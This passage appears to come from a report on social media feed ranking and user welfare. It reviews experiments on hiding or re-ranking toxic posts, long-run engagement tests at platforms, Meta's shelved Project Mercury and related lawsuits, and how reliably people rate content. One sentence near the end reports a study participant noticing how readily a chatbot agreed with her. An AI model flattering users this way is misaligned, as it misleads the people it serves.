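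The algorithm also affects which accounts people follow. Participants whom Gauthier and colleagues moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Participants who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts. Many of the 806 people in the Twitter audit had presumably also found some of the accounts they followed through the algorithm. If so, comparing their two feeds would miss any changes the algorithm had already made to both.

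## Are users better off when hostile content is removed or replaced?

Switching a feed to chronological order changes many kinds of post at once, so it can't show which kind made users better or worse off. Researchers can learn more by changing only one kind of post. Hostile posts are an obvious choice, because the model of harmful yet engaging content predicts that hiding them will reduce use and raise welfare. Experiments since 2022 partly support the prediction about use, but not the one about welfare.

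### How a browser extension edits a feed

A browser extension can change the posts a platform sends before the user scrolls down to them. In their experiment on engagement, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used an extension that sent the text of each post and comment to their own server, which scored it for toxicity. If the score was above a threshold, the extension hid the post and the ones below moved up. On Twitter this typically took 0.4 seconds. The platform's algorithm received no signal that posts had been hidden, and it kept offering as much toxic content as before.

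The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and predicts what share of human raters would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. With a threshold of 0.3, the extension hides text that about three in ten raters or more would be predicted to call toxic. The sentence "Women are not as smart as men" scores 0.63, although it contains no abusive words. The model can also score swearing too high, so a low threshold probably hides some friendly banter.

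*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a more powerful extension that can also reorder posts and add new ones. It intercepts the feed before it reaches the page, sends up to 50 posts at a time to the researchers' server, and displays the list the server returns. The server waited half a second before responding, even for the control group, whose lists it returned unchanged. Otherwise, a slower feed could have reduced use in the treatment groups regardless of which posts it showed.

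These extensions work on computers but not in phone apps. Participants must therefore use social media on a computer, and they still see the ordinary feed on their phones. An extension also changes only its user's feed, so the user's friends still see the hidden posts and may talk about them.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

For the engagement experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads that did not mention toxicity. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. Then, without notice, it began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them. Over six weeks, it hid 6.6% of the posts and comments that the platforms tried to show this group. Allowing for phone use, it hid about 4% of what they would have seen on Twitter and 3% on Facebook.

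| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | no clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Ads per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%, weak evidence) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened per day | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | not measured |
| Toxicity of what participants wrote | −30% | −25% | no clear change |

Hiding posts does not in itself explain the drop in ads, because the researchers counted any ads that the extension removed. Likes and reposts changed little, perhaps because people are willing to read a quarrel but don't want others to see that they approve of it.

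Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites that the researchers had chosen in advance, mainly social media such as Reddit. The extension hid nothing on these sites. Most of the saved time therefore seems to have gone to other feeds. A platform that hid hostile content could lose some of its users' time to rivals that didn't.

The evidence is strongest for Facebook. Across all three platforms, the preregistered index of engagement fell by 0.032 SD, and a broader index that the researchers built later fell by 0.054 SD. When they calculated uncertainty in a more common way, by grouping all of a person's days together, the drop in the broader index was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment had no group whose extension hid harmless posts, so it can't fully separate the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing posts in general. The mix of topics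 in people's feeds hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the extension reduced use by removing, for example, most political posts.

Among the 384 participants who answered a final survey, the researchers found no significant effect on well-being or on how much participants valued keeping the extension for another month. They warn that the survey was too small to settle either question.

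### Curiosity without enjoyment

In a survey experiment, the same researchers showed posts to 4,120 people and varied how many of the posts were toxic. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing.

There is also suggestive evidence that, in a later task, people asked a higher price to read a hateful post than to read a similar neutral one. Swearing without hatred did not change the price they asked, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a cleaner version.

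A platform that counts clicks would treat the two posts alike, and so would a filter with a single toxicity score, although people would probably rather avoid one and enjoy the other. The price is closer to a reflective preference than the click is. Based on the price, hiding hateful posts should help users a little, while hiding profane ones should make no difference.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

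In the 2026 experiment on mental health, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured how people felt. They enrolled 1,394 American desktop users in two waves, one during the 2024 election campaign and one in the summer of 2025. The extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. For 60% of participants, it hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33. For half of this group, it also hid posts that portrayed others as inferior or as outsiders, but this additional filtering made no clear difference. The extension hid posts at random for another 20%, and the remaining 20% kept their ordinary feeds.

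Before the experiment and six weeks into it, participants filled in two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. These ask how often in the past two weeks a person has had symptoms such as nervousness, hopelessness or poor sleep. The main analysis covers the 664 people who used the extension and completed the six-week survey.

Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the treated groups saw. Anxiety and depression symptoms in the treated groups rose by 0.15 SD relative to the controls (95% CI 0.05 to 0.25), or 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and 0.9 points on the 24-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points, compared with a control average of 32%. The researchers used a slightly lower depression cutoff than usual because they left out a question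 about suicidal thoughts. With the usual cutoff, the rise is 9 percentage points.

Hiding random posts did not have this effect. People in that group had symptoms 0.08 SD lower than people with ordinary feeds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the harm probably came from losing toxic posts in particular. The 0.15 SD estimate compares hiding toxic posts with both control groups combined. The effect is 0.20 SD compared with random hiding, which implies roughly 0.12 SD compared with an ordinary feed. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to install a filter, because their alternative is an ordinary feed.

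Demand effects probably don't explain the result. Treated participants were no more likely than control participants to report that their experience of social media had changed, and anyone who noticed the filter would presumably have expected to feel better. More than half of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, but the losses were similar in the treated and control groups.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. It is two and a half times as large as the improvement from leaving Facebook, yet the extension hid only about one item in twelve, and only on computers. Both results could be correct if social media harms people mainly in other ways, such as by making them compare their lives with their friends', and hostile posts offset part of that harm. The researchers valued the harm from hiding posts at about $158 per person over the six weeks, by converting symptoms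 into lost quality of life and valuing that at participants' incomes. This is about twice what the students in the TikTok study would have wanted to be paid to leave TikTok for the same period. The methods are too different for a close comparison, but $158 seems high for a filter that people didn't notice. Small experiments that find a clear effect often overestimate it, so another team should repeat this one before anyone relies on the figure.

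### Why people might miss hostile posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues favor a social explanation. Suppose a man's cousin swears at the town council online every evening because it plans to close a school. The posts are unpleasant, but the man learns from them what his cousin cares about and that half the family agrees. With the filter on, he sees the cousin's holiday photos but misses the fight that everyone discusses on Sunday.

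The most direct evidence is that hiding toxic posts increased loneliness by 0.34 SD. However, the researchers added the loneliness questions late, and only about 170 people, all from the second wave, answered them both before the experiment and six weeks into it. The first wave answered them only at twelve weeks, when the groups differed by 0.07 SD and the true difference could easily have been zero. Combining the waves gives an increase of 0.21 SD. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by similar amounts in both waves, so if loneliness caused the rise, the first wave should have become lonelier too. It may have done so and recovered by the twelfth week, although symptoms across both waves were still 0.13 SD higher then.

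Comparisons between users also fit the social explanation:

- The increase in symptoms was 0.11 SD larger for each standard deviation by which a person's feed contained more posts from ordinary people, as opposed to pages and public figures.
- It was about 0.2 SD for people who mainly used Facebook or X but close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centers on topics more than on personal ties.
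- It was 0.19 SD for Democrats, 0.16 SD for Republicans and 0.03 SD for independents.

The filter also removed more content from users' allies than from their opponents. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts favored the user's own side, 11% favored the other side, and the rest were unclear.

The researchers could not assign people to have more friends or a different party, so something else about these users may explain the differences. One result also fits poorly with the idea that each lost post takes away a little company. People whose feeds had contained more toxic posts lost more of them, but their symptoms did not rise more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues would answer that the number of lost posts matters less than who wrote them.

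The researchers looked for other explanations and found little evidence for them. Hiding toxic posts did not noticeably change how angry participants were or how much discrimination they perceived. Treated participants became slightly less likely to say they had more good qualities than other people, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly. That result could be due to chance once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

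If the social explanation is right, part of the harm may come from filtering one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. The man with the filter is like the student who quits TikTok while others stay on it. If the platform hid the cousin's posts from the whole family, there would be less for him to miss on Sunday. Experiments with an extension used by scattered individuals can't test this, so their results may not predict what would happen if a platform applied the same rule to everyone.

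### Five ways to re-rank a feed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether better posts could displace worse ones. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to one of the five algorithms or to a control group. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election.

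An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Well-being (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show, for example, compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | +0.48* |
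| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | +0.19 |
| All rankers, as reported | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 | +0.32* |

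Polarization here means the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap was typically about 40 points. The rankers narrowed it by about 1.5 points, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the long-run increase in the United States. Stray and colleagues compare this with a ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who used an extension to move polarizing posts down people's feeds on X and narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. The similar results make it more plausible that ranking can affect polarization, even though the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on it.

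The paper reports that, on average, the rankers reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). These averages may describe only the two Uprank Bridging rankers, not all five. They are almost identical to the averages that the paper gives for those two alone, and a simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only +0.13 minutes.

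In the separate estimates, at least two rankers still increased time on X, so X's own ranking did not keep these people there longest. A more constructive feed does not always hold people's attention, though, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by about 17%. The team does not know why X differed from the other platforms.

The "user experience" score comes from four questions about whether, in the past two weeks, a person had a meaningful connection with others on each platform, learned something useful there, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw something they considered bad for the world. The score fell slightly overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests two possible reasons. The team had little chance to try the rankers on users beforehand,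 and more news about the other side may be depressing. Stray and colleagues add that Add News and Challenging Stereotypes both brought in posts from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

Well-being did not change. Participants reported how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The average effect was −0.003 SD, with a confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. Only 53% of participants answered either of the later surveys, but the response rate was about the same among those with and without a new ranker.

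### Can both results be right?

The ranker that moved toxic posts down is most similar to the filter that hid them. The ranker's effect on well-being was between about −0.05 and +0.06 SD, while the filter worsened symptoms by 0.05 to 0.25 SD. If both had the same true effect, estimates this far apart would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The experiments had much in common. The teams shared several members, built their tools together, and both studied American desktop users who leaned Democratic. The election doesn't explain the difference in results either, because the filter had similar effects during the 2024 campaign and outside it.

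One questionnaire covers symptoms and the other covers good moods. Someone who starts sleeping badly and feeling hopeless should still score worse on both, because the second includes items on waking up rested and feeling cheerful. The difference in wording could shrink an effect of 0.15 SD but probably would not eliminate it.

The most plausible explanation is that moving a post down is much milder than removing it. The two Uprank Bridging rankers moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. Users who scrolled far enough could still find the posts that had been moved down, whereas the filter removed nearly everything above a low threshold. The rankers also moved up personal stories and expressions of sympathy, which may have given users some of the social connection that a filter takes away.

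The Challenge may also have changed too little of what people saw to help or harm them. Participants spent an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in their browsers, and the researchers have not yet reported how much participants' exposure to toxic content fell.

But the two rankers that replaced political posts make the social explanation less convincing. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed, and Diverse Approval replaced every post it classified as political or social. Both must have removed many posts by users' friends and allies, yet well-being hardly changed. Although neither ranker changed the comments, where much of the arguing happens, and both replaced the removed posts with other political posts, there should have been some sign of harm if losing allies' political posts makes people anxious and lonely.

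The Challenge therefore gives fairly good evidence that this kind of re-ranking has little effect on the average user's well-being. The evidence that hiding toxic posts does harm is weaker. It comes from one experiment with a surprisingly large effect, and the evidence on loneliness is thin, though the random-hiding group rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people from a single sample to have toxic posts hidden, moved down or covered by a click-through warning, and asking all of them about symptoms and loneliness.

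### Good for society, good for the user

Lower polarization improves a user's own welfare only if the user wants it. Add News reduced polarization more than any other ranker, but it also worsened people's reported experience the most. A government might find that acceptable, but a user who opens Facebook to see her sister's photos might not, since her experience gets worse while the benefit goes mostly to other people.

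When some toxic posts were hidden from participants in the engagement experiment, their own posts became less toxic, so other people had less toxicity to read. Neither hiding experiment measured effects on the targets of abuse, and other research has linked online hate speech to offline violence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest using warnings instead of removal, letting users set their own thresholds, and treating posts by friends more leniently than posts by public figures. Platforms can defend filters as protection for others, but this evidence doesn't support promising readers that they will feel better.

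The Challenge's user experience score combines benefit to the user with benefit to society. It includes a question about meaningful connections, which are good for the user, and one about content that is "bad for the world", for which users have to judge society's interest. Reporting the four answers separately would show which of them fell.

Nobody in these experiments asked whether participants would have chosen the changed feed once they knew what it did. Some might accept a duller feed because they want to think better of their neighbors, while others might object to researchers adjusting their opinion of the other party. Several members of the Challenge team are now building software that will let people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose feeds of this kind. Their choices will show who wants such a feed, but those people may already be less hostile than most, so a randomized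 trial would still be needed to find out whether it serves everyone else.

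## Does aiming at long-run use close the gap?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between a week and two months, but a platform can run a test for years. The best defense of engagement metrics is that their problems come from tracking users for too short a time. Clickbait raises clicks this week, but people tire of it and return less often. By this argument, a company that tracks return visits over many months should end up giving users what they value.

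The model with two selves supports this argument, provided users foresee what a visit will be like. In the earlier example, users visited less often when the feed used cliffhangers and more often when it had a better selection of subjects. The table shows the resulting total use once users know the feeds, assuming the value of a user's alternative on a given evening is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3.

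| Feed | Posts per visit | Evenings with a visit | Average posts per evening | Average utility per evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 56% | 5 | 4.2 |
| With cliffhangers | 14 | 36% | 5 | 2.7 |
| With more on the user's subjects | 14 | 71% | 10 | 10.7 |

In the long run, the cliffhangers add nothing to total use, while the better selection of subjects doubles it.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public evidence with what 18 people, including staff of seven major platforms, shared at a workshop. It uses "retention" for measures of the active choice to use a platform, such as days of use or number of sessions. According to the paper, companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after a test of one or two weeks, but judge a team's work over six to twelve months against a holdout, a group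 of users who do not get the new features.

### How Google measured what users learn

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how people who see poor ads on Google's search page learn to ignore ads. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately. That immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and the variation can be larger than the effect of learning.

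To solve this, they showed both groups the same ads for a period after the test. Suppose one group has had extra ads for three months. If its members click 3% less than the control group once both see the same ads, they must have learned to click less from the extra ads.

This design produces no result until the test is over, so each day the team also showed the extra ads to a newly drawn group of users who otherwise saw the ordinary page. The first group has seen the extra ads for months, so the difference in clicks between the two groups on the same day shows how much the first group has learned so far.

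In ten such tests, people's willingness to click gradually moved toward a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, judged by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which the paper reports was good for both users and the business.

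In this case, a longer horizon did bring the company's interest closer to the user's. But people can easily ignore ads and keep using the search engine, while someone tired of a feed has to give up the whole product to send the same signal.

The evidence from ads on Facebook is less encouraging. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a random group of users who saw no ads in their feeds for years. In an experiment that offered people real payments to deactivate their accounts, users with and without ads did not differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook, though the experiment could have missed a small difference. If years of ads barely change how much people value a product, ads are unlikely to make them leave, so a company aiming for retention has little reason to show fewer.

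### Tests that changed sign

Facebook once tested sending people only a few notifications, chosen partly by a model that predicted which ones users would rate 5 out of 5. Use fell at first, and the company's data scientists let the test run for a year. According to their account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use slowly recovered and ended higher than in the control group, and users were more satisfied. Cunningham and colleagues report two similar reversals. In one, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for randomly chosen users, and the terms against clickbait and ad-filled websites mattered most. In the other, YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos.

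| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Use falls | Use is higher after a year |
| Facebook applies fewer quality terms | Impressions are about 0.4% higher after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time is 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |

A two-week test would probably have favored the wrong version each time, even by the company's own standard. Companies like to publicize cases in which treating users well also helped the company, so the notification and YouTube results may have been selected because they make the companies look good. That concern applies less to the Facebook ranking result, because it comes partly from leaked documents. The early effects were also small, at half a percent or less where figures are available.

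Newer disclosures give less information about long-run use. Meta (2022) explains that Instagram used a model that predicted clicks and sent many of its daily digests to people who were already active and would often have seen the same stories anyway. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports fewer daily notifications and a higher click rate. But dropping the notifications that people click least raises the click rate regardless of how use changes over the following year.

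Ranking by engagement also does well in long tests against chronological feeds. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 election experiment, chronological feeds reduced time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A company that aimed at retention would therefore adjust its engagement formula rather than abandon it.

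It is difficult to learn which weights bring people back, because a ranking formula can have hundreds of terms and testing them would take many large, long experiments. Past data are more plentiful, but they show only correlations. So companies look for quicker signals that predict retention.

### Asking users and ranking by the answers

One such signal comes from surveys about single posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." A platform can collect these opinions by asking a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing this.

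The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers would get actual answers only about 0.35 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

Even so, weak predictions can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another Facebook analysis, a model trained on mild negative feedback, such as clicking the X on a post, raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10%.

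Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. A company can also partly choose the result by how it words the question. Most answers to "worth your time" are favorable because the standard is so low, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the question "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

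Platforms have also surveyed people about their lives as a whole. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, and the share of users who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept on the old ranking for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey should have been able to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD, a third of the effect of leaving Facebook. So the change probably did very little for the average user's well-being, whatever its effect on retention.

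### A reminder to sleep that kept people up

Long tests can also reveal changes in the recommender itself. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyzed a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the recommender raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until it had shown the user one, so each user received at most one extra video this way.

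The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 controls. About 18% of the treated users saw a reminder, against 2% of the controls. In the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended, and total use stayed 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks.

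Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to gather data on whether they liked it. The reminders produced new data, and the recommender adjusted. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in treated users' feeds was about 4% larger than in the control group, and the share of books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained were generally those that fans of celebrity content already tended to see.

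The evidence that use rose is solid, because the groups were large and randomly assigned. The test also appears to have been run correctly, since treated users who never opened the app at night behaved just like the controls. The reason for the rise is less certain. If the reminders caused the whole effect, they raised night use during the campaign week by 93% among people who saw one only because of the boost, which is a large effect for one clip of under thirty seconds. Celebrity entertainment itself also gained less than games did. The researchers can't rule out that the videos made people like the platform more, although viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

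If the recommender did learn from the campaign, researchers need to add a step to Google's method when they apply it to a personalized feed. Under the same rules, the two groups no longer see the same posts, because the recommender has learned different things about each group. A later difference between the groups could come from changes in the users or in their feeds. Researchers could separate the two by deleting what the recommender learned during the test for a random half of the treated users.

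Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep, regret or satisfaction. They found that treated users watched a larger share of the videos they were offered, and they interpret this as a better match between users and videos. The campaign failed at its stated purpose but succeeded by the standard of long-run use, since people came back to watch more over the following weeks.

### Why people may keep using what they don't endorse

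Retention tracks welfare only if users notice that a product has become worse for them and act on it. Suppose the user in the first table doesn't. After the company adds cliffhangers, the user still opens the app on 56% of evenings, out of habit. Average use rises from 5 posts an evening to 7.8, and utility falls from 4.2 to 1.9. However long the company ran the test, it would see a lasting rise in use and no drop in active days.

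Real users probably fall somewhere between these two extremes. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube show that at least some people drift away from content that serves them badly. But the experiment that paid people to cut their phone use found that some use comes from habits formed by earlier use, and many students stay on TikTok although they would pay to have it removed from their campus.

Inertia also affects how people use a product's settings. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2021 Meta document, which a later court case made public, about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Most people did switch it off in the second case, so users are not simply passive, but the default determined the setting for about a third of people.

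A company that looks for whatever keeps people coming back may also find their weaknesses. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) studies a Twitter experiment with 4.9 million users, in which the platform showed some people's posts more widely for two weeks. Each extra like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend about 8 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend more than two extra minutes. The paper advises platforms to direct such attention to these users. They may especially enjoy having an audience, or they may be unable to ignore notifications, and time spent on Twitter doesn't distinguish between the two.

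However long a holdout runs, it compares two versions of the same product. It can show which version people return to more, but not whether they would be better off using neither. Testing that requires paying people to stop using the product.

### What became public in court

Meta ran a study of that kind, Project Mercury, in 2020 and did not publish it. Its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. A filing by American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms made the project public in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal Meta documents quoted in the filing, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

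The school districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing, and told its staff that bad press about the company had tainted the findings. According to Firstpost, one employee disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta disputes the districts' claims and says the study's method was flawed, according to KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*.

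Meta's objection about the press is reasonable, since bad publicity can encourage demand effects. But the larger experiment that Meta ran with outside economists the same year was less prone to these effects and also found an improvement, so the direction of the Mercury result is believable. The quoted sentence doesn't give the size of the effect, so it adds little to what the published experiment shows about harm.

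Mercury is more useful for interpreting the other company experiments. If Meta shelved an unwelcome result, the long tests companies chose to describe probably exaggerate how often their interests match their users'. Documents released through lawsuits have the opposite bias because the plaintiffs' lawyers select them.

K.G.M. v. Meta was a separate case, brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on Meta's platforms. The documents are evidence of Meta's aims, but they don't show how its products affected the people who stayed. Meta and Google argued that nobody could blame their services for complex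 mental health problems.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the word "addiction" in his testimony. But according to Good Morning America, he said "problematic use" is real and described it as spending too much time on the platform. That is close to what economists call a self-control problem, and it amounts to admitting that users would not endorse some of their own use of Instagram.

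The jury found both companies liable in March 2026. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta has appealed. The verdict concerns one woman's injuries, so it is not an estimate of how Instagram or YouTube affects the average user. Meta has since settled other claims, including a $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement shows how much Meta was willing to pay to end the case, but it does not show how Meta's products affect users.

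## Which measures of a person's considered judgment can be trusted?

Someone has to ask users whether they endorse the time they spend, because even years of tracking won't show it. Their answers depend on when and how they are asked. In a study by Khambatta and colleagues, participants favored different articles when they said what they wanted to read than when they said what they would ideally want to read. Facebook users wanted to be paid to leave the platform, but felt better after they left.

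The table lists the main ways of asking. "Before", "during" and "after" refer to the use that the person is judging.

| Measure | What researchers ask | When the person judges | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | Was this post or reply good? | During, or seconds after | Favors what pleases people before they have checked it or acted on it |
| Delayed rating | Looking back some days later, how good was it? | After | Memory fades, and people may have made their peace with the result |
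| Sampled feelings | How do you feel right now? | During, at random moments | Misses whatever people value apart from their mood |
| Regret | Do you regret that session? | After | Depends on which alternatives come to mind |
| Ideal use | How much would you ideally use it? | After, about use in general | Claiming an ideal costs nothing |
| Restriction chosen in advance | What limit do you want from tomorrow? | Before | May be stricter than the person needs |
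| Price | What payment would you need to give it up? | Before | Includes habit and the fear of missing out |
| Values | How important to you is tradition, or caring for others? | Apart from any use | A value in life may not be a wish for a feed |
| Deliberation | What do you want after studying the facts or talking it over? | Before or after | Whoever supplies the facts or joins the talk can sway the answer |

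### Do people give the same answer twice?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and varied the layout so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82.

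When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals in the second study stuck to their choice about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided people, 10 to 18% of a typical person's answers differed from that person's usual choice. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers in two randomly picked sessions 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Accidental selections don't explain this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They were less consistent on the pairs they found harder.

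People's slight preferences between AI answers seem to be unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of answers, then repeat the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had called one answer only slightly better, they often didn't prefer it the second time. The paper therefore tested its models only on pairs where one answer had been judged "much better".

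Random changes of mind matter less in an experiment than in a personalized product because they average out across a large group, but they still make effects harder to detect. If half the variance in a rating is noise of this kind, an effect of 0.1 SD on people's settled opinions will show up as about 0.07 SD, and researchers will need about 3,200 people per group instead of 1,600 to detect it. A company that wants to learn one user's preferences can't average over other people, so it has to ask that user again or ignore the weak answers.

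Question wording causes a different problem, because it can push everyone's answers the same way. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the question alone can shift the preferences people express about an AI system's behavior. Some of this effect is tolerable in an experiment if both groups answer the same question. Comparing ratings from studies that worded the question differently is much riskier.

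### What changes after two days

People give immediate ratings before they have acted on what they read. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension for two weeks. After a conversation with a chatbot on a topic such as travel or homework, the extension asked them to rate the answer on a five-point scale. If a later email seemed to concern the same matter, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings. This happened for 71 of 182 conversations, after an average of 44 hours.

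People changed their trust rating in 40 of the 71 cases and lowered it in 32 of those. The average fall was 0.38 points. They changed their relevance rating more often, in 54 cases, but raised it in a third of those.

The fall in trust is weak evidence on its own. It would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five qualities that people rated, and all the data came from eight people. High ratings also tend to fall by chance when people repeat them, and no comparison group rated the answers again without a related email.

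Participants' reasons for changing their ratings are more informative. One repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, and a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings. Both made their second judgment with facts they had lacked the first time. Ratings might change much less after a delay in which participants learn nothing, so researchers should wait for an outcome, not just a set number of days.

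One participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. Measuring a person's judgment can therefore change it, so a control group should answer the same questions on the same schedule.

### What regret measures

Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, asked 21 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate their regret after social media sessions over a week. Across 1,445 ratings, regret correlated only weakly with session length (0.20) and more strongly with having stayed longer than intended (0.48). Regret was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale after midnight, when the alternative was usually sleep, even after the researchers adjusted for session length.

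About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person. A single survey question about whether someone regrets using Instagram will miss most of that variation.

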